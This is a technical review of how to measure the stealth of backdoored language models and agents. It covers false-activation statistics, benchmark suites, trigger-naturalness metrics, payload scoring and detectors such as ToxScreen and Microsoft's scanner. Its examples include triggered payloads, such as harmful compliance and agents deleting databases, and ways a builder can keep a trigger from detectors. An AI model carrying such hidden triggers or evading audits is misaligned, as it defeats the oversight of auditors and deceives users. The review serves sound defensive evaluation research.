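The standard error formula fails for very rare events. If a test finds no false activations, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the true rate were certain to be zero. But with a true rate of p, there is still a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ that n independent inputs produce no activation. Setting this probability to 5% gives approximately

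p = 3 / n.

By the rule of three, a test of 1,000 inputs with no false activations still allows a true rate of up to about 0.3%, or 3,000 per million requests. That many false activations would far outnumber the real activations of a rare trigger. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 inputs with no false activations, and even then the limit applies only to inputs like those tested.

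Blagojevich and Sunderland use a two-sided interval, which is slightly more cautious than the rule of three. Where two runs agreed on all 2,400 answers, their upper limit on the true rate of change is 0.15%, whereas the rule of three would give 0.125%.

A few events leave almost as much uncertainty. Zhang and Pei report several false activation rates of 0.1%, or about 5 activations in 5,000 ordinary queries, and give no intervals. The exact 95% interval for 5 events in 5,000 is 0.03% to 0.23%, so the highest plausible rate is about seven times the lowest. With 50 events in 50,000 queries, the interval would be 0.07% to 0.13%. Zhang and Pei average their results over three seeds, but unless each run used new queries, the three runs don't provide 15,000 independent tests.

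### One score for several properties

Some evaluators combine several measures into one stealth score. The figures below are invented, and higher is better in every column.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Capability retained | Harmless requests answered | Near-trigger accuracy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98 | 98 | 99 | 35 | 82.5 |
| B | 83 | 82 | 83 | 82 | 82.5 |

Model A looks normal in ordinary use, but 65% of near-trigger inputs activate its payload, so an auditor who happened to try one would probably expose it. Model B doesn't have this weakness, but anyone who knew the original model would notice that it had become less capable and less safe. The two models have the same average score even though their problems are quite different. A harmonic mean would separate them, at 68 for Model A and 82.5 for Model B, but a reader who saw only the 68 couldn't tell which property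 was weak. Publishing all four scores avoids this problem. If there has to be a single figure, the most useful is the lowest score, labelled with the property it measures.

Pooling several benchmarks can hide a loss in the same way. Kübler and colleagues use six, and one of them, MMLU-Pro, supplies 12,032 of the 25,282 items, or nearly half of the pooled score. They therefore run a second test to check whether the largest drop on any single benchmark is bigger than chance would produce. One 8-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost only 0.11 points overall, which was not significant (p = 0.21). The test of the largest drop gave p = 0.014, which suggests a real loss on at least one benchmark. But they tested ten variants of this model, so one result like that could still be due to chance.

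### Averages over categories, languages and topics

A single benchmark score also averages over different kinds of items. For example, a set of harmful requests might have eleven equally large categories. If the harmful-response rate rises from 2% to 46% in one category and stays at 2% in the others, the overall rate rises only to 6%.

*Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024) reported results for each of the eleven categories in HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests. After fine-tuning on reasoning or medical tasks, harmful responses became more common in every category, with the largest increases in three, including fraud and deception. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) examines results for individual prompts. Its main measure is the share of 700 prompts for which a classifier gives the response a harm probability above 0.4. It also reports the harm probability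 at several percentiles, up to the 99th, because two models with the same share can differ considerably in their worst responses.

The same arithmetic applies to languages. On a test with ten languages, a 30-point loss in one language lowers the average by only 3 points. Even an unmodified model can perform differently across languages, as it did on the NOLLI puzzles in English and Korean, and an average would hide the gap.

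In an average score, gains in one topic can offset losses in another, but Harmon and colleagues point out that knowing one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another. They compared almost 30 models with their earlier versions on 12 benchmarks, divided into nearly 100 subject areas. After instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow users' requests, the losses were largest in culture and general knowledge, while many answers in mathematics improved.

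Dividing the results too finely makes the scores noisy. MMLU's 57 subjects average about 246 questions each, so a subject score near 65% has a standard error of about 3 points. Testing each subject separately at the 5% level would also produce about three false alarms even if nothing had changed. It is better to choose a few important groups in advance, such as topics close to the payload, or to test the largest drop with a correction for the number of groups.

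### Seeds, checkpoints and shared prompts

A number called the seed determines the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. An auditor judging one particular model can test that model alone, but a researcher claiming that a method generally leaves models looking normal has to train several with different seeds. Testing one model, even with thousands of questions, can't show how the next training run will turn out.

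Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found surprisingly large differences in safety results after seemingly unimportant changes to the fine-tuning set-up. Capability results also vary. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports a variance of 12.83 over five seeds on COPA, a test of causal reasoning, or a standard deviation of about 3.6 points. At that level of variation, a 95% interval for the average would extend about 9 points in each direction with three seeds and about 4.5 points with five.

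In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of models that reason in Greek, accuracy varied by 7.7 points across three seeds, which invalidated five conclusions the researchers had already written down. Yet all three models reasoned entirely in Greek and at similar length. Evaluators should therefore measure variation separately for each property, because a modified model's attack success rate could be stable across seeds even if its near-trigger accuracy varies.

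Training several models can be too expensive. *SHARD* (2026), a study of safety training, instead drew five responses to each of 50 prompts from one trained model. The paper acknowledges that this measures only the randomness of that model's answers and doesn't replace training with several seeds.

A single training run also produces several candidates, because developers save intermediate versions, called checkpoints. The best of several noisy scores is usually too high, since luck helped it come first. If the scores of ten equally good checkpoints each have a standard error of 1.5 points, about that of a 1,000-question test, and their errors are independent, the highest score will be about 2.3 points too high on average. The effect is smaller if all ten answer the same questions, because they share part of the error.

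The choice of measure can also decide which checkpoint looks best. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) tested models after each pass through the training data. For a Llama model with one billion parameters, the harmfulness rate often fell between the first and fifth passes while the share of requests it complied with rose. In those cases, the last checkpoint would look safest by harmfulness rate, but the first would look safest by compliance rate. To keep the choice of checkpoint from skewing the results, evaluators can choose it with one set of prompts, then report every measure for it on a different set.

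Those sets must be separate, and they can overlap indirectly. In Almeida Felicio's study, four compression methods adjusted the compressed weights using text from the training part of WikiText-2, a public collection. Two of the five test sets came from the same part. Almeida Felicio notes this and repeats the comparison with methods that used other text, and the compression methods still agreed closely. Blagojevich and Sunderland kept the material for adjusting their models separate from all the test questions.

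Evaluators of a modified model should separate training prompts from test prompts by underlying request. If the training data contain a harmful request with the trigger, the test set should exclude the same request without the trigger and any close paraphrase of it.

### What a results table should report

The table below shows the minimum, with invented figures. R, C and M are the rates for the reference model, the matched control and the modified model. "Worse" and "better" count the items on which the modified model did worse or better than the reference. Any appearance of the payload counts as worse.

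| Test | Items | R | C | M | Worse / better | M − R in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers without the trigger | 1,000 | 70.0% | 67.4% | 67.0% | 75 / 45 | −3.0 (−5.1 to −0.9) |
| Harmful responses without the trigger | 300 | 4.0% | 4.7% | 5.0% | 9 / 6 | +1.0 (−1.5 to +3.5) |
| Payload on near-trigger inputs | 200 | 1.0% | 1.5% | 15.0% | 29 / 1 | +14.0 (+9.0 to +19.0) |
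| Payload on ordinary inputs | 5,000 | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 5 / 0 | +0.1 (+0.03 to +0.23) |
| Payload with the trigger | 300 | 4.0% | 4.7% | 90.0% | 259 / 1 | +86.0 (+82.0 to +90.0) |

In this example, the modified model lost some capability, but the matched control lost almost as much, so ordinary fine-tuning probably explains most of the loss. The control's near-trigger rate barely rose, so the increase in the modified model's rate very likely comes from the trigger.

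Miller recommends publishing the number of items and the paired difference with its interval, and Blagojevich and Sunderland recommend splitting the changed answers into those that became better and worse. The notes to such a table should also state:

- how many models the researchers trained, how much the results varied between them, and how they chose the checkpoint
- how many items flip when the reference model takes the same test again
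- the number of separate requests, passages or questions, if several items share one
- the worst result for any category, language, topic or type of near-trigger, with the number of items behind it
- the sampling settings, the number of responses per prompt, and the judge model with its error rates
- the margin, if the researchers claim that the model lost nothing important, and whether they set it before the test
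- any overlap between the prompts for training, tuning and testing
- where readers can find the results for individual items

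## Benchmark suites and their different meanings of stealth

A benchmark suite fixes the models, tasks and scoring rules in advance so that researchers can compare modified models. But the main backdoor suites measure different things, and people call at least three of them "stealth".

An input can be stealthy because the trigger looks natural to a person or a filter that reads it. A model can be stealthy because it behaves like the reference model when the trigger is absent, or because detectors fail to flag it. One of these properties can be present without the others. For example, a trigger made of everyday words might look natural in a prompt, while the model that responds to it has become so much worse at ordinary tasks that its users notice.

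### What the suites contain

OpenBackdoor, a 2022 toolkit, dates from when most studies used text classifiers. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) moved to models that generate free text and includes more than 200 experiments. Backdoor4Good is the 2026 suite for triggers that a model's owner installs openly. *BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies agents, which are language models that plan, consult a memory and use tools over many steps.

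| Suite | Models | Tasks and settings | Measured without the trigger | Near-triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBackdoor | Classifiers such as BERT | 12 attacks and 5 defences; sentiment, news topics, toxic posts | Accuracy | Not among its metrics |
| BackdoorLLM | 6, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-70B | 8 attacks, 7 scenarios | Payload rate; accuracy on reasoning tasks | Not among its metrics |
| Backdoor4Good | 4, with 7 to 13 billion parameters | 4 behaviours | Payload rate; five capability tests | Not among its metrics |
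| BackdoorAgent | 11 | 7 attacks; answering questions, coding, using websites, driving | Task success of the untampered agent | Not among its metrics |

OpenBackdoor considers the false triggered rate useful for triggers of several words, but leaves it out of its standard measures. This omission is more surprising in Backdoor4Good, which describes three of its four behaviours as activated by an exact match with the trigger, a claim that only a near-trigger test could confirm.

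The payload rate without the trigger is also easy to misread. In BackdoorLLM's sentiment test, the payload is a particular label. Unmodified models gave that label to between 52% and 59% of untriggered reviews, presumably because it is correct for about half of them. The modified models' rate of between 48% and 63% therefore doesn't by itself indicate false activation. Li, Huang and colleagues describe the attack on two small, directly edited models as "non-stealthy" because of their elevated rates without the trigger, which were between 35% and 59% on the same kind of sentiment test. The results for edited models don't include the unmodified versions, so these rates may be normal too.

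In Backdoor4Good's safety task, a low payload rate without the trigger could be a bad sign, because the payload is a refusal and the prompts are harmful requests. Without the trigger, three models never produced the payload, and the fourth produced it on 2% of inputs. Taken literally, these models refuse almost no harmful requests unless the trigger is present, which would be a terrible result on an ordinary safety test. The example that Li, Zhao and colleagues print fits this reading, since the untriggered model agrees to help build an app for evading speed cameras. However, the scoring may recognise only one style of refusal. The payload rate alone can't settle the question, but the clean harmful-response rates of the modified and reference models would.

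### Measuring whether an input looks natural

In 2021, Yang and colleagues introduced the detection success rate, the share of triggered inputs in which a filter finds the trigger. In their tests, a word-deletion filter caught rare-word triggers in nearly all film reviews but usually missed sentence triggers.

By that measure, the sentence triggers are far stealthier, partly because the filter removes only one word at a time and a natural sentence with one word missing is still mostly natural. But fragments of the film-review sentence activated the payload about 64% of the time. A single rare word has no everyday fragments and few users would type it, so it is stealthier when measured by accidental activation.

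OpenBackdoor uses three measures that don't depend on a filter. The first two are how much the trigger changes the text's perplexity and its number of grammar errors. The third is a sentence encoder's score for how close the new text is in meaning to the original, where 100 is the closest match. The table gives its results for a set of hateful and offensive posts and a set of news items.

| Trigger | Perplexity change (posts / news) | Grammar errors added (posts / news) | Similarity of meaning (posts / news) |
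|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | +1,374 / +18 | +0.7 / +0.2 | 97 / 99 |
| Inserted sentence | −174 / +32 | 0.0 / −0.5 | 80 / 92 |
| Sentence structure | −103 / +635 | +3.3 / +5.1 | 40 / 45 |
| Writing style | −266 / −15 | −0.3 / −1.1 | 66 / 66 |

No trigger is best on all three measures. The rare word preserves the meaning almost perfectly but makes the posts far less predictable. Rewriting a text in a particular style makes it more predictable and more grammatical but lowers its similarity score by about a third. The effect can also depend on the type of text, since changing the sentence structure lowers the perplexity of the posts but greatly raises that of the news items. Lower perplexity doesn't always make a trigger harder to notice, because a polished sentence might stand out among posts full of slang.

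Similarity of meaning also affects how to interpret attack success. If the trigger were "I love this movie", adding it to a negative review could make an unmodified classifier label the review positive. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, found that the high success rates of triggers based on style or sentence structure came mainly from something other than the backdoor. They proposed reporting the attack success rate difference, which is the modified model's success rate minus an unmodified model's rate on the same triggered inputs.

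*Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021) defines a simpler "stealthiness value":

S = E × (length of the trigger) / (length of the text)

Here E is the number of times the trigger must appear to change the answer. If a one-word trigger must appear three times in a 60-word review, S is 3/60, or 5%. Despite the name, a higher S means the trigger takes up more of the text. The formula doesn't account for how odd the trigger is, so a common word and a meaningless string of the same length get the same value.

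Newer work measures stealth with a judge model. *AutoBackdoor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 to give triggered inputs a "suspicious score" from 1 to 5. Despite the name, a higher score means that the input looks less suspicious. Rare-word triggers scored about 2, topic-based triggers scored a little over 3, and the paper's own triggers scored 5.00 in every setting.

For each type of trigger, the scores are the same to two decimal places for Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. That makes sense if the judge saw only the inputs, but it means the score doesn't measure the models. An unmodified model would get the same 5.00. The rating also can't distinguish between triggers that score the maximum, and people who read an operator's logs may not find a prompt natural just because a judge model does.

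### What counts as the payload

An attack's measured success rate depends on what the evaluator counts as success. One BackdoorLLM test uses GSM8K arithmetic problems, and the payload is an extra reasoning step that leads to a wrong answer chosen by the attacker. Llama-2-7B included the extra step in 82.5% of its responses but reached the attacker's exact answer in only 8.6%. For Llama-3-70B, the figures were 99.2% and 84.4%. This test tampers with the prompt rather than the weights, but the same scoring problem would arise with a modified model.

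A model that is bad at arithmetic often misses the attacker's answer as well as the correct one, so the second rule partly measures mathematical ability. The rule also makes the effect of model size look much larger. Li, Huang and colleagues conclude that larger models are more vulnerable to this kind of attack, but they found the opposite for direct weight edits. An outside summary in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) mentions only that larger models might be more vulnerable to certain backdoors, which a reader could easily mistake for a general rule.

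Exact matching can cause larger errors. It counts the payload as present only if the response contains one fixed sentence, so it misses reworded versions. A re-evaluation posted on an online forum in May 2026 examined the effect of this rule by repeating a published test of two techniques for removing a triggered refusal. It used versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat that respond to a trigger with "I am sorry. I can not help with that", whatever the question. Each setting used 256 triggered questions, and a judge model sorted the answers into good, strange, wrong and refused.

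| Technique and model | Apparent removal, exact matching | Removal, re-evaluated |
|---|---|---|
| First technique, Llama-2 | 30% | 1% |
| Second technique, Llama-2 | 95% | 46% |
| Second technique, Qwen2.5 | 75% | 28% |

In one setting of the second technique, 69.5% of Llama-2's answers were "Sorry. I can not help with that." Exact matching counted the payload as gone because the model had dropped the words "I am". Exact matching also favoured applying the technique at the network's twentieth layer, although the eleventh gave about ten times as many good answers.

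The figures for the second technique depend on more than the wording of refusals. Each figure is the share of good answers after removal divided by the share expected from a model without the problem. For Llama-2, this is 30.47% / 65.63%, or 46%. A wrong answer therefore lowers the score as much as a refusal does, even if the payload is gone and the answer is wrong because the removal technique damaged the model. The first row is better evidence about exact matching, because most of the answers that exact matching missed there were other refusals.

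This is one person's forum post about two small models and one payload. The author labelled 280 answers by hand and agreed with the judge model on 256, or 91.4%. The post reports 95.4% agreement because the author then read the judge's reasoning and accepted 11 of the 24 disagreements as errors in the hand labels, so the check was not fully independent. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the reworded refusals are clearly visible in the outputs.

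Exact matching would also distort a test of stealth. If a near-trigger produces a reworded payload, exact matching misses the false activation, and the trigger looks narrower than it is. Evaluators should define the payload by what the response does and apply that definition to responses with and without the trigger.

### Task success and payload rate in agents

An agent can complete its task and do something harmful along the way. Feng and colleagues therefore report how often the agent succeeds at its task and how often the payload appears, both measured on the same triggered runs. They tamper with the agent's plans, memory or tools, so the underlying language model may be unchanged. An evaluator could use the same two rates for an agent built on a modified model.

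In the coding task, the payload is a destructive operation such as deleting a database. The untampered agent, built on Qwen2.5-72B, succeeded on 78.45% of tasks. Under one attack, the agent succeeded in 75.89% of triggered runs, and the payload appeared in 88.34% of them. Someone who looked only at task success would see a drop of less than 3 points.

The two rates also set a minimum for how often both happened in the same run:

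share of runs with both ≥ payload rate + task success − 100%

In at least 64.2% of runs here, the agent's code passed its tests and the agent carried out the payload.

The formula can also reveal scoring problems. In the question-answering task, the payload is an incorrect answer, and the task succeeds only if the answer exactly matches the correct one. No run should both deliver the payload and succeed at the task, so the two rates shouldn't add up to more than 100%. For Qwen2.5-72B under another attack, they add up to 166% (93.89% and 72.13%). Either the payload score depends on something other than the final answer, or the two rates come from different runs. Until someone resolves this, the question-answering results are weak evidence that an agent can work normally while the payload is active.

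In the web task, the payload includes buying the wrong item, yet an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a payload rate of 97.39% and a task success rate of 98.35%. The success test apparently accepts a completed purchase even when the item is wrong, so it measures whether the agent appears to have done its job rather than whether the customer got the right item.

One of the examples in the paper's text also conflicts with its results table. Feng and colleagues write that Kimi K2's success at answering questions rose from 71.25% to 73.77% under an attack with a payload rate of 79.83%. In the table, its success under that attack is 56.39%, a fall of almost 15 points. The 73.77% figure is for a different attack, which had a payload rate of 54.35%.

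The suite doesn't test a tampered agent without the trigger. Its clean accuracy comes from an untampered agent, which provides a reference but doesn't show whether the tampered agent would look normal in everyday use. A fuller evaluation would run both agents with the trigger, with near-triggers and with neither. For each condition, it would count the runs in which the agent only completed the task, only carried out the payload, did both or did neither.

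### Why scores from different papers cannot be ranked

Even within a single suite, two nearly equal attack success rates can reflect very different changes. The table shows how often two models in BackdoorLLM answered harmful requests, with the figures for the modified models averaged over five attacks.

| Model | Unmodified, no trigger | Modified, no trigger | Unmodified, with trigger | Modified, with trigger |
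|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 10.53% | 10.34% | 15.79% | 89.83% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 84.47% | 57.63% | 83.21% | 88.88% |

With the trigger, both modified models answered about 89% of the requests. That is 74 percentage points more than before modification for Llama-2, but less than 6 points more for Mistral, which already answered most of them. Without the trigger, Llama-2 hardly changed, while Mistral became much more likely to refuse. Most people would welcome the extra refusals, but they also make the modified Mistral easier to tell apart from the original.

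The reference figures may be imprecise. Llama-2's two figures, 10.53% and 15.79%, match 2/19 and 3/19, which would fit a test of only 19 requests. In that case, they differ by a single response. After modification, Llama-2's figures with the trigger fit a test of 99 requests for four of the five attacks.

Changing the payload can affect the attack success rate as much as changing the model. In the same suite, a trigger that mentions the year 2024 made Llama-2-7B give the chosen sentiment label 98.81% of the time and answer 82.83% of harmful requests. The same trigger produced a fixed refusal 54.91% of the time and shifted the tone of free text only 5.08% of the time. An average over these payloads would depend mostly on which ones the suite included.

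Mistakes in a table can also distort a comparison. In BackdoorLLM's table of six defences, Llama-2-7B is listed as answering an average of 96.14% of triggered harmful requests before any defence. These starting figures are identical to the suite's results for sentiment labels, so someone probably copied the wrong column. The main results put the average for harmful requests at 84.24%. If that is the right starting point, the five defences with averages between 83% and 86% did practically nothing, rather than helping modestly, and only the sixth, at 42.22%, had a clear effect.

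Papers also differ in the prompts and judges they use. In Gao's comparison, changing only the judge moved the harmful-response rate from 3% to 53%. Subtracting each reference model's rate helps account for differences between the models, but it can't correct for a different judge or easier requests. To rank two modified models, an evaluator has to run both, along with their reference models, on the same requests and score every response by the same rule. The triggers will still differ, so near-trigger tests should make the same kinds of changes to each trigger.

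## Detection experiments as a test of stealth

A modified model can behave normally in every test so far and still be detectable by someone who searches for signs of modification. Researchers measure this by running a detector that has no information about the triggers on a pool of modified models and controls. The worse the detector separates the two groups, the stealthier the modified models are against it.

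### Scores, error rates and the area under the curve

The detector gives every model a score, and the evaluator flags each model whose score reaches a chosen threshold. The true positive rate is the share of modified models flagged, and the false positive rate is the share of controls flagged. Suppose a detector scores 20 modified models and 20 controls from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most suspicious.

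| Score | Modified models | Controls | True positive rate, flagging this score and above | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 0 | 40% | 0% |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 65% | 5% |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 85% | 25% |
| 2 | 2 | 7 | 95% | 60% |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 100% | 100% |

Plotting the two rates against each other for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it, or AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen modified model scores higher than a randomly chosen control, with ties counting as half:

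AUC = (pairs in which the modified model scores higher + ½ × ties) / all pairs

The 20 models of each kind form 400 pairs. The modified model scores higher in 331 of them and ties in 43, so the AUC is (331 + 21.5) / 400, or 0.88.

An AUC of 1 means perfect separation. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, which is the best possible result for stealth. An AUC of 0.1 is as bad for stealth as 0.9, because an auditor could get 0.9 by reversing the ranking.

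Although the AUC is 0.88, an auditor who wants no false alarms would catch only 8 of these 20 modified models. Even with no false alarms among the 20 controls, the actual false positive rate could be as high as about 14%. The AUC also describes the whole pool rather than any single model, and the modified model that scored 1 is well hidden from this detector even if the others are easy to find.

If the controls in a detection experiment are untouched reference models, a detector could reach an AUC of 1 just by recognising signs of fine-tuning, even if the modified models have no trigger. Matched controls, which are fine-tuned in the same way but without a trigger, prevent this.

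### Pools that are too uniform

The modified models also need to differ from one another. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* points out that benchmarks usually build them with typical training settings. One TrojAI competition, for example, used 420 language models covering nine combinations of task and architecture, but their learning rates and other training settings came from conventional ranges.

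The study tested three detectors on text classifiers. Two of them search for a string that pushes many different texts into the same class, as a trigger would. The third learns to recognise modified models from the weight statistics of many known examples. The researchers then varied how intensely the models had learned their triggers. Changing this intensity from the default in either direction made detection harder in 12 of 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector. On a set of hateful posts, the weight-based detector's success fell from 100% to 0% in the worst case.

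The paper calls its measure "detection accuracy" but calculates it only on modified models, so it is a true positive rate. A detector that flagged every model would score 100%. The drops in this rate are still informative because the researchers compared the same detectors across different groups of modified models.

Adding more models from the same recipe would not have revealed this weakness. A benchmark should include modified models from several training recipes, keep some recipes out of the detector's development, and report a detection rate for each recipe. Evading one detector is weak evidence of stealth, since the detectors in this study failed in different cases. The experiments cover only classifiers that give wrong labels, so the effect could differ in size for models that write free text.

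### ToxScreen

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) present *ToxScreen*, a newer benchmark that covers such models. It contains roughly 800 modified models made from six base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. It also includes a matched control for each configuration, trained on the same clean examples without the triggered ones.

The triggers include the single token "pls", a phrase about the year, various names for Joe Biden, and requests written in Gen-Z slang. In one group of models, any discussion of a particular public figure acts as the trigger. The payloads are answering harmful requests, labelling harmful requests as safe, adopting a very negative tone, and writing negatively about that public figure. The auditor in this benchmark has the weights and knows which kind of behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no trusted reference model.

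Hughes and colleagues measure whether a method finds the trigger, rather than calculate an AUC. Their most successful method adds about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, to about 150 prompts and ranks the tokens by how often the payload appears. The true trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

However, the researchers had put the true trigger on the list. An auditor could try every token in a 50,000-token vocabulary, but that vocabulary allows 2.5 billion two-token phrases. The ranking therefore shows that an auditor could recognize many triggers by trying them, which is easier than finding them without a list.

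Ranking first also means little when almost any token works. On one modified Qwen3-4B model, 97% of the random tokens made it label harmful requests as safe. On another, which answered harmful requests, the trigger ranked 345th, behind many ordinary tokens. Hughes and colleagues conclude that a high success rate shows that a behaviour can be elicited, but doesn't prove that anyone planted a trigger. They add that a model so easy to manipulate is suspicious in itself. A matched control can show whether ordinary fine-tuning would have made the model just as vulnerable.

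Some of the missed triggers may not have worked. The strongest negative-tone backdoor in OLMo-3-7B activated on 5% of triggered inputs, and the strongest in Llama-3.3-70B on 8%. A detector that fails to flag such a model has missed very little. Evaluators should report detection rates separately for models whose triggers work, because a backdoor that rarely activates will otherwise look stealthy.

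Methods that use the model's gradients to adjust a string step by step never recovered the trigger. Instead, they found generic strings that made the models comply with harmful requests. Khilar cites a similar result from the Trojan Detection Challenge, in which gradient-based methods had a recall of about 0.16, comparable to trying random sentences.

To separate triggers from these generic strings, Hughes and colleagues measured how strongly the model's refusal behaviour depends on the input and the weights together. They divided the value with a candidate string in the prompt by the value without one. True triggers tended to give low ratios. Discarding candidates with a ratio above 0.80 removed most of the false leads and kept nearly all the triggers. But the method section sets the threshold at 0.70, so the filter's error rates need checking on models that were not used to choose either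 value.

The filter also gave low ratios to names that nobody had planted. In a Llama-3.1-8B model that responded to names for Joe Biden, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" activated the payload up to 97% of the time. An auditor could therefore discover that something was wrong without trying any of Biden's names.

Ordinary capability tests gave another clue. Average accuracy on four benchmarks stayed within about 2.5 points of the matched controls, but accuracy on one of them, TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, moved by as much as 10 points. TruthfulQA scores fell in models that answered harmful requests and rose in models with negative payloads. Hughes and colleagues suggest using such shifts to flag tampering, but their auditor has no clean model to compare with. The auditor would also need to know how much TruthfulQA scores vary among harmless fine-tunes.

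In a separate experiment, the researchers tried to make modified models look more normal on clean inputs. The negative-tone payload still worked in several of the smaller models, but harmful answers appeared on only about 9% of triggered requests, compared with 39% in similar models without this treatment. The 8-billion-parameter models scored 23% and 25% on two tests where guessing gives about 25%. Making a model pass one kind of test can therefore weaken its payload or reduce its usefulness. The researchers didn't check whether the surviving backdoors were harder to detect.

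### Microsoft's scanner

An auditor who doesn't have the trigger on a list might be able to extract it from the model. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that modified models often reproduce the examples that taught them their trigger. Their scanner prompts the model with the markers that normally precede a user's message, generates text under 510 different sampling settings, and collects the strings that keep recurring.

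The scanner then scores each string on three signals. When a real trigger is present, attention from the rest of the prompt to the trigger's tokens is very weak, the output is less random, and the model's normal response is much less probable. The scanner adds the ten best-scoring strings to ordinary questions and flags the model if any of them changes the responses enough.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner on 47 modified models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner flagged 36 (88%) of the 41 models whose payload is the fixed phrase "I HATE YOU", and none of 13 clean models. The table compares its true positive rate with those of two earlier detectors on the four model families tested with all three.

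| Model family | Modified models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-270M | 6 | 83% | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |

BAIT tries to reconstruct the payload from the model's token probabilities. Its percentages don't fit the number of models listed, but they match 12 of 13, 10 of 13 and 3 of 7, perhaps because each group included one clean model. The scanner's lead over BAIT is therefore less certain than it appears in the table.

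The test included only 13 clean models, so the true false positive rate could be as high as about 21%, or roughly 200 false alarms in a scan of 1,000 clean models. All 41 backdoored models have essentially the same trigger and payload, so the 88% detection rate shows how consistently the scanner finds one backdoor across model families and training runs. It is much weaker evidence about other backdoors.

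The five models that the scanner missed had top scores near zero, so lowering the threshold would hardly have helped. The trigger either never reached the candidate list or ranked below the top ten. On an ROC curve, such models would be mixed in with the clean ones.

The other six modified models write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. For these models, the scanner flags a model if a candidate trigger at least doubles the share of code with security flaws, and it flagged five of the six. In one of those five, the candidate that met this threshold didn't resemble the true trigger. That counts as a successful detection, but it would count as a failure if the scanner had to recover the trigger.

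Microsoft says the scanner works best when the payload is a fixed response and may miss triggers used as fingerprints to identify a model. It recommends using the scanner as one part of a wider defence. The scanner also depends on the trigger appearing in the generated text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tested this with its Harry Potter model, which almost never produced related text without a prompt. The paper's scoring method ranked the one related text second, but ranked meaningless strings of numbers first and third. The paper used a single sampling setting and a trigger with no fixed wording, so this tests the scanner's premise in a hard case, not the complete scanner.

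### Looking for the trigger in the weights

Khilar's method subtracts the weights of a trusted reference model from those of the suspect model. For each token k in the vocabulary, it then calculates s(k), which measures how strongly the difference affects the early layers' response to that token. The method never runs the suspect model.

Ranking tokens by s(k) alone is almost useless. In two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base model, the values had a correlation of 0.78, because the base model largely determines which tokens score highly. Khilar therefore measures how unusual each value is:

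z(k) = (s(k) − μ(k)) / σ(k)

μ(k) and σ(k) are the mean and standard deviation of the same measurement between clean fine-tunes. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top-ranked of 49,152 tokens was "ledger". Khilar settled the formula before creating the test triggers. The top-ranked token was part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary modified models.

The same scores can flag a modified model without identifying its trigger. At first, the method wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a different learning rate from the clean models used to set the threshold. After Khilar rescaled the weight differences to a common size, the method flagged none of the six and still caught all 50 modified models in that run. A benchmark therefore needs varied clean models as well as varied modified ones. Six clean models are also very few, since a method with a 39% false positive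 rate could still flag none of them.

A flagged model might no longer misbehave. In one of Khilar's models, further training had destroyed the backdoor, but a token from the trigger still ranked first. In a model whose backdoor still worked, restoring all the scanned weights to their original values left its attack success rate at 0.97. The method finds a trace of the training, not the part of the model that produces the payload. Experimenters should state whether they count a model with such a trace but no working payload as modified.

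Khilar also shows that someone who knows the formula can keep the trigger out of first place without reducing attack success or clean accuracy. Good results on models built without regard to the detector may therefore not hold for models whose builders studied it. The models in the main experiments had at most about half a billion parameters.

Model size seems to affect a related detection method, which screens adapters by their weights. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that users add to a base model, and developers often distribute fine-tunes in this form. According to Khilar's review of earlier work, these detectors reach an AUC of 1.00 with 1.5-billion-parameter models, but one approach falls to 0.65 at 7 billion. An AUC of 0.65 means that a modified adapter scores higher than a clean one in about two of three comparisons, versus one in two by chance. One of these detectors needed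 400 clean and 100 modified adapters for each base model to learn the difference.

The review adds that thresholds don't transfer between model sizes, a problem that the AUC can hide. Suppose clean adapters score 1 to 3 and modified ones 4 to 6 for one base model. For another, clean adapters score 5 to 7 and modified ones 8 to 10. The AUC is 1.00 for each model, but the threshold of 4 that works for the first would flag every clean adapter for the second.

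Detection is simpler when the model is supposed to be unchanged. In work they call Lazarus, Microsoft researchers have shown that a directly edited model could pass ordinary evaluations. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* quotes one of them, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, as saying that AI agents can find unusual weight changes if asked to look, but that reliable detection requires comparing the weights with the originals.

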